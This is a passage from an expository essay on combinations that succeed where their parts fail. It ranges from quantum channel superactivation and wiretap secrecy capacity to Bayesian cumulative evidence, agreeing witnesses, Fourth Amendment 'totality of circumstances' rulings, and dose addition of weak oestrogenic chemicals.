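where *Q* is the quantum capacity. A private Horodecki channel has *P* above zero, so its joint quantum capacity with *A* is also above zero. The theorem allows *A* to be arbitrarily large, but Smith and Yard also give a small example. It combines a private Horodecki channel with a 50 per cent erasure channel, each with a four-level input (the size of two qubits), and the joint capacity is greater than 0.01 qubits per use.

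*Onset of superactivation of quantum capacity* (Parentin, Bergh and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to see where this number comes from. It shows how to encode and decode so that one use of the pair acts like a much simpler channel for a single qubit. With probability ½ the qubit arrives intact. Otherwise it loses its phase and also flips with probability *p* = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414. Bob knows which of these two cases occurred.

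If Alice sends half of an entangled pair, the coherent information is 1 in the good case. In the bad case it is −*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability *p*, here about 0.979. The average is

½ × 1 − ½ × 0.979 ≈ 0.0107,

or roughly one qubit for every 94 joint uses. This is a lower bound, and the true capacity may be higher.

Smith and Yard's pair works because the two channels have zero quantum capacity for different reasons, and neither reason applies to the two together. Not every pair of zero-capacity channels works. Two 50 per cent erasure channels together are still symmetric between receiver and environment, so the no-cloning argument still applies. Two Horodecki channels together still produce only the weak kind of entanglement. An ordinary classical line also has zero quantum capacity, and according to the survey *How Deep the Theory of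 Quantum Communications Goes* (2021), adding one to a quantum channel does not increase the channel's quantum capacity.

The effect also appears within a single channel. Smith and Yard describe a channel that applies the private Horodecki channel with a small probability and the erasure channel otherwise, and tells the receiver which it applied. Each component has zero quantum capacity, but the mixture has positive capacity when that probability is above 0 and below 0.0041. Over two uses, the mixture sometimes applies one component and then the other, which gives the sender one use of each channel.

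### Seventeen uses

Capacity concerns an unlimited number of uses, which nobody can test directly, so Parentin and colleagues asked how many uses would be enough to show the effect. They measured *fidelity*, the probability that Alice and Bob's final qubits pass a test for perfect entanglement. Fidelity for a qubit cannot exceed ½ with the Horodecki channel alone, however many times Alice and Bob use it, or ¾ with the erasure channel alone. Parentin and colleagues found an explicit code that reaches 0.75013 with 17 uses of the pair.

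Estimates from general formulas had put the number of uses needed in the thousands, with one at about 100,000. Seventeen uses are enough, but a better code might need fewer. Parentin and colleagues propose the code as a protocol for an experiment and point out that existing machines control more than 17 qubits. However, the code's fidelity exceeds ¾ by only 0.00013. Extra noise from the equipment could easily erase that margin, so a real demonstration would probably need more uses or a better code. A fidelity of ¾ is also far from reliable transmission.

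Optical equipment may be another way to test superactivation. Smith, Smolin and Yard (2011), in *Gaussian bosonic synergy*, found pairs that show it among *Gaussian* channels, a family that includes simple models of optical fibre. One member of a pair can be a channel that loses half the light. They thought existing technology might be able to produce their examples. But *Standard super-activation for Gaussian channels requires squeezing* (2012) proves that pairs of the known kind need *squeezed* light, in which the noise in one property is below its usual quantum minimum. Without squeezing, every Gaussian channel that fails for the Horodecki reason also fails for the no-cloning reason, so both channels in such a pair would fail for the same reason.

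### When no error is allowed

*Zero-error capacity* is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with no chance of error, whereas ordinary capacity allows a small chance of error. Even for classical channels, zero-error capacity is not additive, so the joint capacity of two channels can exceed the sum of their separate capacities. But if two classical channels each have a zero-error capacity of 0, their joint zero-error capacity is also 0.

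*Entanglement can Completely Defeat Quantum Noise* (Chen, Cubitt and colleagues, 2011) explains why two classical channels that each have no zero-error capacity also have none when used together. A classical channel has no zero-error capacity exactly when any two inputs can produce the same output, since otherwise the sender could use two inputs that the receiver never confuses. Suppose two such channels are used together, with any two joint inputs (*a*₁, *a*₂) and (*b*₁, *b*₂). Some output *y*₁ can come from either *a*₁ or *b*₁, and some output *y*₂ can come from either *a*₂ or *b*₂. Both joint inputs can therefore produce (*y*₁, *y*₂), so the receiver cannot always tell them apart. This result holds even though the zero-error capacities of classical channels are not additive in general.

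The argument splits each joint input into parts and considers them separately. But a quantum sender can use inputs that are entangled across the two channels, and the parts then have no separate states to consider. Chen and colleagues prove that there are two quantum channels, neither of which can send even one classical bit without some risk of error, however many times the sender uses it. By using both channels together, once each, the sender can transmit quantum information perfectly. This result is more extreme than Smith and Yard's, where the pair needs many uses to become reliable.

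They also found that shared entanglement can take the place of the second channel. If Alice and Bob already share an entangled pair, Alice can send a classical bit through one of the two channels with no chance of error. The channel cannot do this on its own, and entanglement alone cannot send a message at all.

Whether superactivation is possible also depends on what the channels carry and whether the sender and receiver share entanglement. *Zero-error classical capacity of qubit channels cannot be superactivated* (2012) rules the effect out for channels that carry single qubits. *Quantum interaction can superactivate cheating under parallel repetition* (2026) shows that the zero-error classical capacity cannot be superactivated if the sender and receiver share entanglement from the start. With that entanglement, the zero-error *quantum* capacity can be superactivated for a single use, but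 not over many uses.

Quantum teleportation helps explain this last difference. With shared entanglement, transferring one qubit perfectly takes two classical bits. Two perfect one-bit lines, each used once, can therefore transfer a qubit together, although neither can alone. Over many uses the difference disappears, because either line alone can transfer one qubit for every two uses. The lines succeed together simply because their bits add up to the required two, and each line's single-use capacity is zero partly because half a qubit is rounded down.

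### Secret messages on classical lines

In 2008 Smith and Yard knew of no classical analogue of superactivation. Holger Boche and Rafael Schaefer later found one for secret messages. Boche says in Phys.org's *Beyond encryption* (2013) that, to the best of his knowledge, it is the first classical case in which "zero plus zero is greater than zero". Boche and Schaefer studied a *wiretap channel* with an active attacker, who listens to the transmission and also interferes with it. The *secrecy capacity* is the rate at which a sender can reliably send messages to the receiver without the attacker learning them.

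Two lines can each be unable to carry a secret for different reasons. On the first, the attacker hears little but can send signals that the receiver cannot distinguish from real ones. The receiver could tell them apart if it shared a random choice of code with the sender, but the two have no way to agree on one. On the second line, messages get through despite interference, but the attacker hears everything.

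Two channels that each have no capacity can carry a message together, because the sender can use the second channel to tell the receiver which code to use on the first. The attacker can overhear this, as long as he cannot use it to choose his interference. In *The Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel*, Nötzel, Wiese and Boche (2015) later explained more clearly when such pairs exist.

This does not contradict the additivity proof for ordinary capacity, which assumes noise with fixed probabilities and messages that need not be secret. Here an opponent chooses the interference, and the message must be secret. Secrecy makes a difference. The title of Schaefer, Boche and Poor's *Super-Activation as a Unique Feature of Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2016) suggests that two channels that are useless for ordinary messages under this kind of interference stay useless together. Parentin and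 colleagues still say superactivation has no classical counterpart, which is right for ordinary capacity but too broad if secrecy capacity counts.

### What a capacity of zero leaves out

A severed cable and a 50 per cent erasure channel both have a quantum capacity of zero. But the erasure channel can help transmit quantum information when combined with certain other zero-capacity channels, while a severed cable never can, so a capacity of zero does not fully describe what a channel can do.

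Sometimes a second measurement on a channel alone shows that another channel can activate it. A private Horodecki channel has zero quantum capacity but positive private capacity, which by Smith and Yard's inequality guarantees that some partner will activate it. *Quantum incapacity from observable shadows* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a single channel that activates every finite-dimensional channel of this type. The new channel also has zero quantum capacity, but for neither of the two previously known reasons. Someone with access to its environment could estimate the average result of any measurement at least as precisely as the receiver can, but could not reconstruct the receiver's state.

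A channel may be useful in combination even if its private capacity is also zero. Smith and Yard asked whether private capacity could itself be superactivated, and Zhu and Wang report that two preprints from September 2026, one of them their own, show that it can. By combining that result with their new channel, they obtain two channels that each have zero private capacity, and therefore zero quantum capacity, but have positive quantum capacity together. One of the two combines an erasure channel with the new channel, so the example uses three components.

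These results are recent. Zhu and Wang used large language models to help develop their proofs, which they say they verified themselves. Their activation theorem proves only that a suitable code exists. The code may need very large blocks, and the rate may be too low to be practical.

Additivity therefore has to be proved separately for each kind of capacity. Cubitt, Chen and Harrow (2009) point out in *Superactivation of the Asymptotic Zero-Error Classical Capacity of a Quantum Channel* that many capacities are additive. The ordinary classical capacity of a quantum channel cannot be superactivated because it is zero only if the output does not depend on the input at all. In 2011, Chen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether two quantum channels with positive classical capacities could have a joint capacity greater than the sum of their individual capacities.

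Chen and colleagues' result does not show how common such pairs are, because they chose one channel at random within certain constraints but built the other to match it. According to the 2012 work on qubit channels, most quantum channels that cannot send a bit without error in one use are also unlikely to do so when used jointly. Zhu and Wang's theorem, however, covers every finite-dimensional channel with positive private capacity and zero quantum capacity. These results are all about communication channels and give no estimate of how often locks, drugs or pieces of evidence that fail separately would succeed together.

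## Can weak evidence be strong in combination?

Each piece of evidence can be treated as a channel for establishing a conclusion. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades over whether several arguments that each fail to establish a conclusion can do so together. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew responded to the suggestion that failed proofs of God's existence might count for something as a group by saying that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, that is no reason to think ten will. Richard Swinburne answered in *The Existence of God* (1979) that ten leaky buckets can hold water if someone jams them together so that solid parts of each cover the holes in its neighbours.

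### Raising a probability and passing one half

Swinburne's reply depends on a distinction between two ways an argument can succeed. *An Analysis of Richard Swinburne's The Existence of God* (Internet Infidels, 2010) explains that the premises of a correct *P-inductive* argument give the conclusion a probability above one half, while those of a correct *C-inductive* argument need only raise its probability, even slightly. Another Internet Infidels essay points out that calling an argument C-inductive is therefore a modest claim. When Swinburne applies the term to the cosmological argument, which reasons from the existence of the universe to the existence of God, he means only that the universe is some evidence for God. He plans to collect several C-inductive arguments and show that together they make a P-inductive one. An argument that is C-inductive but not P-inductive fails alone because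 it contributes too little, like one person pushing the van.

The blogger exapologist, in *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, gives the example of a murder that either Smith or Jones committed. Both men left fingerprints on the gun. Smith had a strong grudge against the victim and lives five minutes away. Jones merely disliked the victim, is a terrible shot and lives an hour away. A fairly reliable acquaintance also spoke to Jones at his house ten minutes before the murder. According to the post, no single fact makes either man's guilt more likely than not, but together they point to Smith.

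The example fails if there are only two suspects and they are equally likely to be guilty at the start, because even slight evidence against Smith then raises the probability of his guilt above one half and so is already P-inductive. If the police instead start with a thousand possible suspects, a grudge can count against Smith and still leave him very probably innocent.

### Ten weak items

Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis *H* is true with the probability that it is false. For evidence *E*,

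new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 1,000, and an item of evidence is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose there are ten such items, all *conditionally independent*, meaning that if we knew whether the hypothesis was true, some of the items would give no information about the others. Their likelihood ratios then multiply to 1,024, so the odds become 1,024 to 1,000 and the probability is about 51 per cent.

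The probability rises slowly at first, although all ten items are equally strong. The first item adds only 0.1 percentage points. The probability is about 3 per cent after five items and 34 per cent after nine, and the tenth item adds another 17 percentage points. Someone who measured the effect of each item alone and added up the results would expect a final probability of about 1 per cent.

Taking logarithms lets us add the items' contributions instead of multiplying them. Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, and reaching even odds takes about 9.97 bits, so ten items are just enough and nine are not.

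Ten copies of one report provide no more evidence than one copy. If ten newspapers reprint the same agency story, the first copy may double the odds that the story is true. Given the first copy, the other nine would have appeared whether or not the story was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1,000. Similarly, Swinburne's stacked buckets would still leak if their holes lined up.

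Most real evidence lies between these cases. The joint likelihood ratio for two items is exactly the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second *given the first*. An investigator can therefore take items one at a time without error, as long as she weighs each one given those she has already counted.

Flew is right about arguments that have no evidential force. Such an argument multiplies the odds by 1, and so do ten of them combined. But a failed proof can still contain evidence. "The burglar wore size 11 boots, the suspect wears size 11 boots, so the suspect is the burglar" fails as a proof, but the matching size is still evidence against the suspect. Flew and Swinburne could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the traditional arguments for God contain evidence in the same way.

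### Chains and selected evidence

Not every collection of arguments combines in the way Swinburne wants. *A cumulative case for existence of god* (Law, 2017) describes an argument that some theists call cumulative. It starts from a being that exists necessarily, then argues in turn that this being is all-powerful, is a person, knows everything and is supremely good. Each step adds a claim to the conclusion, so the steps form a chain. If each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent, and further steps would lower it. If any step fails, the conclusion loses its support, whereas losing one item of independent evidence for a single claim weakens the case.

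Deductive arguments also combine differently. If two valid arguments have the same conclusion but different premises, we can merge them into one argument whose premise is that at least one of the two sets of premises is true. In a passage reproduced in *Graham Oppy on the Cumulative Case for God*, the philosopher Graham Oppy warns that the merged argument need not be better than the originals. A reader who is certain that both sets of premises are false has no more reason to accept the merged argument than either original.

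The result of combining evidence also depends on which evidence is included. The post on Smith and Jones grants, for the sake of argument, that five considerations, such as religious experience and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe, bring the probability of God's existence to 90 per cent. It then adds five on the other side, including pointless suffering and studies in which prayer had no effect, and estimates that the probability falls back to about 50 per cent. This changes the odds from 9:1 to 1:1, so the contrary evidence would need a joint likelihood ratio of one-ninth. The numbers are guesses, as the post more or less admits, but its complaint about selection is sound, since someone could convict Jones by mentioning only his fingerprints and his dislike of the victim.

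The post concludes that arguments for God do no better together than separately. A commenter, Tim, objects that this goes too far, since a combined case might show that the evidence is nearly balanced even when any one argument alone would leave the odds heavily against God. He seems to be right on the post's own figures, because five arguments that each fell short of one half together offset everything on the other side.

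### When irrelevant items stay irrelevant

All ten items in the calculation had some force alone. Evidence can also be individually *irrelevant*, which means that each item is exactly as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Whether irrelevant items can matter together depends on conditional independence, and the proof takes one line. Let the items be *E*₁ to *E*ₙ. Then

*P*(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ | *H*) = *P*(*E*₁ | *H*) × … × *P*(*E*ₙ | *H*) = *P*(*E*₁ | not *H*) × … × *P*(*E*ₙ | not *H*) = *P*(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ | not *H*).

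The first and last equalities hold because the items are conditionally independent, and the middle one holds because each item is irrelevant on its own. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many items there are. Conditional independence is one of the conditions under which we can infer from the failure of each part that the whole set fails.

Two coin tosses can serve as an example of evidence without conditional independence. Suppose the hypothesis is that the two results differ. As with the one-time pad, either result alone leaves the probability at one half, but both together determine whether the hypothesis is true.

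The two tosses are independent overall, because neither coin affects the other. But if we suppose that the results differ, the tosses are no longer independent, because one result determines the other. An investigator should therefore check whether pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, given the hypothesis or its negation, rather than whether they are unrelated overall. The ten useful items are conditionally independent but correlated overall. Each is more likely if the hypothesis is true, so finding one makes the others more likely.

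Two pieces of evidence that each favor a hypothesis can also count against it when combined. Suppose a shed has two doors, and a burglar always forces exactly one of them, choosing each equally often and leaving the other locked. On nights without a burglary, the owner leaves both doors open one night in five and otherwise locks both. An open front door is then two and a half times as likely on a night with a burglary as on a night without one, and the same is true of an open back door. But if both doors are open, there was no burglary. A detective who multiplied the two ratios would raise the odds of a burglary more than sixfold, when the correct odds are zero.

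### Witnesses with no credibility

The theorem has played a large part in a debate about agreeing witnesses. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but Lewis argued that their agreement can make it highly probable, because they would be very unlikely to agree if they were not telling the truth. He wanted to justify our trust in memory in the same way. He also thought that each report or memory needs some slight credibility to begin with.

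In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued against Lewis that the witness example shows no initial credibility is necessary. As long as the witnesses are independent, he thought, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only plausible explanation. BonJour was at the time defending *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If he was right about the witnesses, beliefs with no support of their own could support one another.

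Michael Huemer's *Probability and Coherence Justification* (1997) replied with essentially the theorem above. If a witness has no credibility, she is as likely to give her report when it is false as when it is true. If the reports are also conditionally independent, their agreement is as likely when the story is false as when it is true, so it provides no support. Erik Olsson reached the same conclusion, and in *Against Coherence* (2005) he argued that agreement can amplify credibility that witnesses already have but cannot create any.

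Suppose a getaway car is equally likely to be any of ten colours, and two witnesses each guess at random. If both say green, the probability that the car was green stays at 10 per cent, because the chance of both guessing green is 1 in 100 whatever colour the car was. This contradicts BonJour's intuition that their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the car was green.

Huemer later changed his mind, and argued in *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) that coherentists can reject the independence assumption behind the proofs. Changing the example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that the witnesses are either all honest, with probability 1/10, or all liars, and that each liar picks one of the nine wrong colours at random without talking to the others. One witness's report of green is still worthless as evidence. She says green with probability 1/10 if the car is green,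 since only an honest witness would say so, and with probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10 if it is any other colour.

Now two witnesses say green. If the car is green, they both say so exactly when they are honest, which has probability 1/10. If the car is another colour, both must be liars who happen to pick green, which has probability 9/10 × 1/81 = 1/90. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. A third witness who agrees raises the probability of green to 90 per cent, although any one of the three reports alone would have left it at 10 per cent.

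These witnesses never confer, so they are independent in the everyday sense, which may be all BonJour meant. But their reports are not conditionally independent given the car's colour, because the witnesses are all of the same kind and nobody knows in advance which kind. Agreement is evidence that they are the honest kind, and honest witnesses are right about the car. If a separate draw decided each witness's honesty, the theorem would apply again and the probability would stay at 10 per cent for any number of witnesses.

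BonJour's claim is therefore false for witnesses who meet the theorem's conditions and can be true for others. Whether this rescues coherentism is less clear. The example assumes a one-in-ten chance that the witnesses are reliable. A follower of Lewis could fairly call that a kind of initial credibility, although it applies to the witnesses as a group and makes no difference to any single report. The example also assumes that liars would tend to give different answers. If they would all have said green to protect someone with a red car, three matching reports would be much weaker evidence.

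### Telling two groups apart

Statisticians find the same gap when they compare groups. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by half a standard deviation on some measurement, with the usual bell-shaped spread in each. The groups overlap so heavily that someone guessing a person's group from this measurement alone would be right about 60 per cent of the time, using the best dividing line, which is halfway between the two averages.

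Suppose there are 20 such measurements and they are independent within each group. Adding up a person's 20 scores multiplies the difference between the group averages by 20, but multiplies the spread by only √20, or about 4.5, because high scores on some measurements offset low scores on others. The groups are therefore 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, standard deviations apart on the total, and the guesser is right about 87 per cent of the time.

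*The Univariate Fallacy*, a LessWrong forum post, is named after the argument that two groups cannot be distinguished because they overlap on each variable. Its example has 40 independent variables, each taking a value from 1 to 4. A value of 2 is 1.75 times as likely in one group as in the other, so someone who guessed the group from that value alone would be wrong about four times in ten. The post then draws a random member of the first group and multiplies the 40 likelihood ratios. In its sample run, 13 of the 40 values were more likely in the wrong group, but the combined odds still favoured the right one by about 158,000 to 1.

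These results depend heavily on the measurements being independent. If the 20 measurements had a correlation of 0.5 with one another within each group, using all of them would raise the guesser's success rate only from 60 to about 63 per cent, and even an unlimited number of such measurements would not raise it above 64. Measurements of people or animals are often correlated, so a long list of small differences does not by itself show that two groups are easy to tell apart.

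A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different doubt. A straight line separates the two groups in the post's diagram, so a weighted sum of the variables would give a new variable on which the groups hardly overlap. On this view, each variable fails alone only because the variables were poorly chosen. The post's author accepted the mathematics but replied that some variables are more natural than others. A botanist measures stem length and petal colour, and a weighted mixture of the two seems artificial. The commenter also pointed out that no weighted sum separates the groups if one lies inside a sphere and the other outside it, so an investigator would have to look at the variables jointly however she mixed them.

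### Two results that just miss

Researchers often report evidence as a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, many treat a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so a reader who counts significant results would count neither of two studies with p-values of 0.06.

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a method for combining such studies. *Assessment of the Extent of Corroboration of an Elaborate Theory* (Karmakar and Small, 2020) gives this case and reports a combined p-value of 0.02 if the two tests are independent.

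Fisher's method starts by multiplying the p-values, which gives 0.0036. This product alone would overstate the evidence, because multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a number smaller than either. The method therefore calculates how often two independent studies of a non-existent effect would give a product this small or smaller. For two studies with product *x*, that probability is *x*(1 − ln *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. With *x* = 0.0036, it is about 0.024.

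The method does not always strengthen the evidence. Two p-values of 0.5 combine to about 0.60, which is weaker than either. But ten p-values of 0.2, none of them significant on its own, combine to about 0.04.

A combined result also establishes less than it may seem to. Karmakar and Small reanalyse a 1982 study of whether workers at a battery factory in Oklahoma were carrying lead dust home to their children. It compared 33 children of workers with 33 similar children whose parents did not work there. The researchers tested five predictions, including that the workers' children would have more lead in their blood, and that the children of workers who washed less carefully before leaving work would have the most. The p-values ranged from 0.00007 to 0.42. Fisher's method combines them into roughly 0.0000014, which is very strong evidence that *at least one* of the predictions holds. The p-value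 for the claim that *all* of them hold is the largest of the five, 0.42, which is hardly evidence at all. Karmakar and Small find neither number satisfactory, and develop tests for the claims in between, such as that at least three of the five predictions hold.

Karmakar and Small also consider where errors come from. Several tests that reject the idea of no effect may add little to a single one if the tests depend on each other. Karmakar and Small therefore look for parts of the evidence that are nearly independent and vulnerable to *different* biases, so that a flaw in one comparison does not undermine the others. In Swinburne's image, they are looking for buckets with holes in different places.

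### The minivan in Arizona

American courts have to decide how weak evidence combines when they review a police stop. Under the Fourth Amendment, an officer may briefly stop a vehicle if the facts give "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, which requires much less than showing that a crime is more likely than not. In January 1998, Border Patrol agent Clinton Stoddard stopped a minivan that Ralph Arvizu was driving on dirt roads in southern Arizona and found about 124 pounds of marijuana. Prosecutors could use the marijuana as evidence only if Stoddard already had reasonable suspicion when he made the stop.

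The Department of Justice's brief in *United States v. Arvizu* (2001) lists the ten facts the trial judge relied on. The roads bypassed a checkpoint and had little traffic. The van had passed the only recreation area nearby. It was travelling around the time of a shift change, when smugglers were most active, and smugglers in the area used minivans. It slowed sharply when Arvizu saw the patrol vehicle, and he looked stiff and nervous. Stoddard did not recognise the van as a local one. Two children in the back sat with their knees raised, as if their feet were resting on cargo. They waved mechanically for several minutes without looking at Stoddard. The van was registered to an address in a neighbourhood that smugglers often used.

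The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that seven considerations deserved no weight. The judges said that slowing down on seeing the police is a normal reaction, and that cargo on the floor of a van is too common to indicate anything. They also dismissed the waving, the driver's failure to acknowledge the agent, the address, the unfamiliarity of the van and the recent discovery of drugs in another minivan. That left the route, the shift change and the general popularity of minivans with smugglers. The judges found these three insufficient, both separately and together.

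The appeals court pooled the evidence only after discarding most of it. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the initial odds that such a van was carrying drugs were 1 to 200, and each of ten independent facts was 1.5 times as likely if the van was carrying drugs as if it was not. All ten together would raise the probability to about 22 per cent. If the court gave seven of them no weight, the probability would be under 2 per cent. Dismissing any one fact would still look reasonable, because so few vans carry drugs that nearly every van with that fact would be innocent.

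The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in January 2002. According to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Arvizu*, the Court found that the lower court's method contradicted earlier rulings and that its result was wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion held that judges must look at the totality of the circumstances, which rules out a "divide-and-conquer analysis". The government's brief had pointed to a 1968 precedent, *Terry v. Ohio*, in which two men took turns walking past a shop window and repeatedly conferred with a third. Each act was innocent on its own, but a policeman who watched the whole pattern suspected a robbery and found two guns.

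The appeals court worried that weighing every circumstance case by case leaves citizens and police unsure what is allowed, so it wanted to state clearly which facts could count. The government replied that such rules would be either too crude to fit the facts or too numerous for an officer to apply in seconds.

Judges still disagree about what the ruling forbids. In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), the US Supreme Court reversed another lower court on the same ground. At about two in the morning, a police officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle. Two people ran from a car as he arrived, and the driver began to reverse with a rear door still open. The lower court set aside the call and the running passengers, and found that the hour and the car's movement were not enough. The Supreme Court thought the passengers' flight changed what the reversing meant, because most drivers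 whose passengers suddenly ran off would at least check the doors before moving. In likelihood-ratio terms, reversing with a door open is much stronger evidence *given* the flight than without it.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that any readable judgment has to go through the factors one at a time and give some of them no weight, and that the majority had done so itself. The majority never mentioned the make of the car, for example. Her defence of the method is correct if the court weighs each factor in light of the others. It is less certain that the lower court did that for the flight, and Jackson allowed that the flight perhaps deserved some weight.

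Critics of *Arvizu* worry instead that officers can now assemble suspicion out of almost anything. The law journal note *United States v. Arvizu*, which defends the decision, describes the common objections that it encourages racial profiling and lets police stop a vehicle for any reason. One of the dissents in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Valdes-Vega* (2013), by Judge Harry Pregerson, illustrates this worry. Pregerson listed the grounds for stopping a driver on a busy California motorway: he was going faster than the traffic and changing lanes without signalling, he looked Hispanic, he kept his eyes on the road, and he had a clean Ford pickup with Mexican plates. Pregerson did not think these added up to reasonable suspicion.

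The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. Pooling multiplies the weights an officer assigns, so if ten facts each deserve a likelihood ratio of 1 but receive 1.5, the odds rise nearly sixtyfold. An officer can also overcount facts that share an innocent cause. A driver who is nervous around police may slow down, sit stiffly and avoid the officer's eye, and an officer who treats these as three separate signs is counting one sign three times. Finally, if the officer would also have found it suspicious for the driver to look at him, then keeping his eyes on the road should not count against the driver. If smugglers do one of these more often than innocent drivers, they must do the other less often, so the two cannot both be evidence of smuggling.

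## What do experiments on combinations find?

Experimenters can test a group of factors one at a time in two ways. They can start with none and add a single factor in each test, to see whether any is enough alone. Or they can start with all of them and remove a single factor in each test, to see whether any is necessary. Toxicologists usually use the first design and geneticists the second. Each design misses some factors that matter, and both miss the factors in some arrangements.

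Suppose a cellar has three pumps and stays dry only when at least two are running. Someone who tests each pump alone will see the cellar flood every time and might conclude that none of the pumps helps. If someone else runs all three and switches off one at a time, the cellar will always stay dry, and they might conclude that it doesn't need pumps.

| What keeps the cellar dry | Adding one pump at a time | Removing one pump at a time |
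|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Every pump is enough | No pump is necessary |
| All three together | No pump is enough | Every pump is necessary |
| Any two of the three | No pump is enough | No pump is necessary |

With three pumps, the two designs cover every combination, because switching off one pump also tests the other two together. The second person has therefore seen all three pairs succeed, and their only mistake is to ask which single pump made the difference. With ten pumps, any five of which are enough, again no single pump makes a difference in either design, but the two designs cover only 22 of the 1,024 combinations.

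If the capability is monotone, meaning that adding parts never removes it, then adding parts one at a time identifies only those that are minimal sufficient sets by themselves. Removing parts one at a time identifies only those that belong to *every* minimal sufficient set. When any two of three parts are sufficient, the minimal sufficient sets are the three pairs, and no part belongs to all of them, so neither method identifies any part.

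Removing a part can also be a channel. For example, a cellar might stay dry when one pump is switched off but flood when two are. An experimenter who finds that a system survives the loss of each part separately has therefore shown only that no single loss is enough to break it, as in Mill's example of Columbus and Newton.

### Eight weak chemicals

Some industrial chemicals weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. Toxicologists have often judged such chemicals one at a time by the *no-observed-effect concentration* (NOEC), the highest tested concentration at which the response does not differ significantly from that of untreated controls. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) asked whether these chemicals could have an effect together when each was below its own NOEC.

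The team used genetically modified yeast cells that carry an oestrogen receptor and change colour when a chemical activates it. The eight chemicals included bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. The team mixed them in proportion to their potency so that no single chemical would dominate. With each chemical at half its no observed effect concentration (NOEC), the response reached up to 40 per cent of the maximum.

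In *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk about this work, Kortenkamp describes a mixture in which each chemical was at half its *EC1*, the concentration that produces 1 per cent of the maximum response. The response to each chemical alone was too small to measure, but the response to the mixture was clear.

The chemicals did not need to change one another's action for this to happen. They all activate the same receptor, so each can stand in for a portion of another, and their doses add up like the efforts of the people pushing the van. Toxicologists call this *dose addition*. For any given size of effect, let ECᵢ be the concentration of chemical *i* that would produce the effect alone, and let *c*ᵢ be its concentration in the mixture. The mixture produces the effect when

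*c*₁/EC₁ + *c*₂/EC₂ + … + *c*₈/EC₈ = 1.

*Independent action* is the usual model for chemicals that work by unrelated routes. It combines their separate effects using the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Eight chemicals that each produce 1 per cent of the maximum effect therefore produce 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent, together. Adding the effects would give 8 per cent.

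How far dose addition departs from these figures depends on how steeply the response rises with the dose. On a standard S-shaped curve, multiplying the dose by *m* multiplies the ratio *e*/(1 − *e*) by *m* to the power *n*, where *e* is the effect as a fraction of the maximum and *n* is the slope. Under dose addition, eight chemicals at half their EC1 are equivalent to one chemical at four times its EC1. The ratio is 1/99 at an effect of 1 per cent, so with a slope of 2 it rises to 16/99, an effect of about 14 per cent. Each chemical alone would produce an effect of about 0.25 per cent, and the eight separate effects add up to about 2 per cent. With a slope of 1, dose addition and adding the separate effects both give about 4 per cent.

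Kortenkamp gives slopes of between 1 and 2 for many oestrogenic chemicals in this test, and explains that the shallower the curves, the more chemicals a mixture of weak doses needs to have a measurable effect, so his group chose eight. With only two or three, they might have measured no effect and learned very little from that result.

Dose addition predicted the measured responses very well, whereas independent action and the simple sum of effects both predicted much smaller responses. Kortenkamp points out that anyone relying on the simple sum would have wrongly concluded that the chemicals were enhancing one another. The eight chemicals have no interaction on the scale of doses but a large one on the scale of effects. The interaction terms in a set of channels depend on the scale of measurement in the same way.

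His group also mixed eleven weak chemicals with oestradiol, the natural hormone, using 50,000 parts of the weak chemicals to one part of the hormone. Each weak chemical was again present in an amount too small to have a measurable effect by itself, but together they nearly doubled the hormone's effect. This result counts, at least in yeast, against the argument some people had made that such chemicals could not matter beside a hormone thousands of times as potent.

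Yeast cells lack many of the processes that occur in an animal. After Kortenkamp's talk, an audience member objected that feedback controls in a whole body could change the result, and Kortenkamp agreed that each new type of test needs its own experiments. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* later reported that fish exposed to several oestrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone, showed a joint effect of more than 50 per cent. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, extended the work to mixtures of up to 17 chemicals. They describe dose addition as a good predictor in cell tests generally, although some studies have found small departures from it.

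### What "no observed effect" can hide

If eight chemicals each have exactly no effect, independent action predicts that their mixture has none either. Dose addition can still predict an effect, because doses that are each below a threshold may together exceed it. To choose between these predictions, an investigator would need to know that the separate effects are zero, which a no observed effect concentration (NOEC) does not establish.

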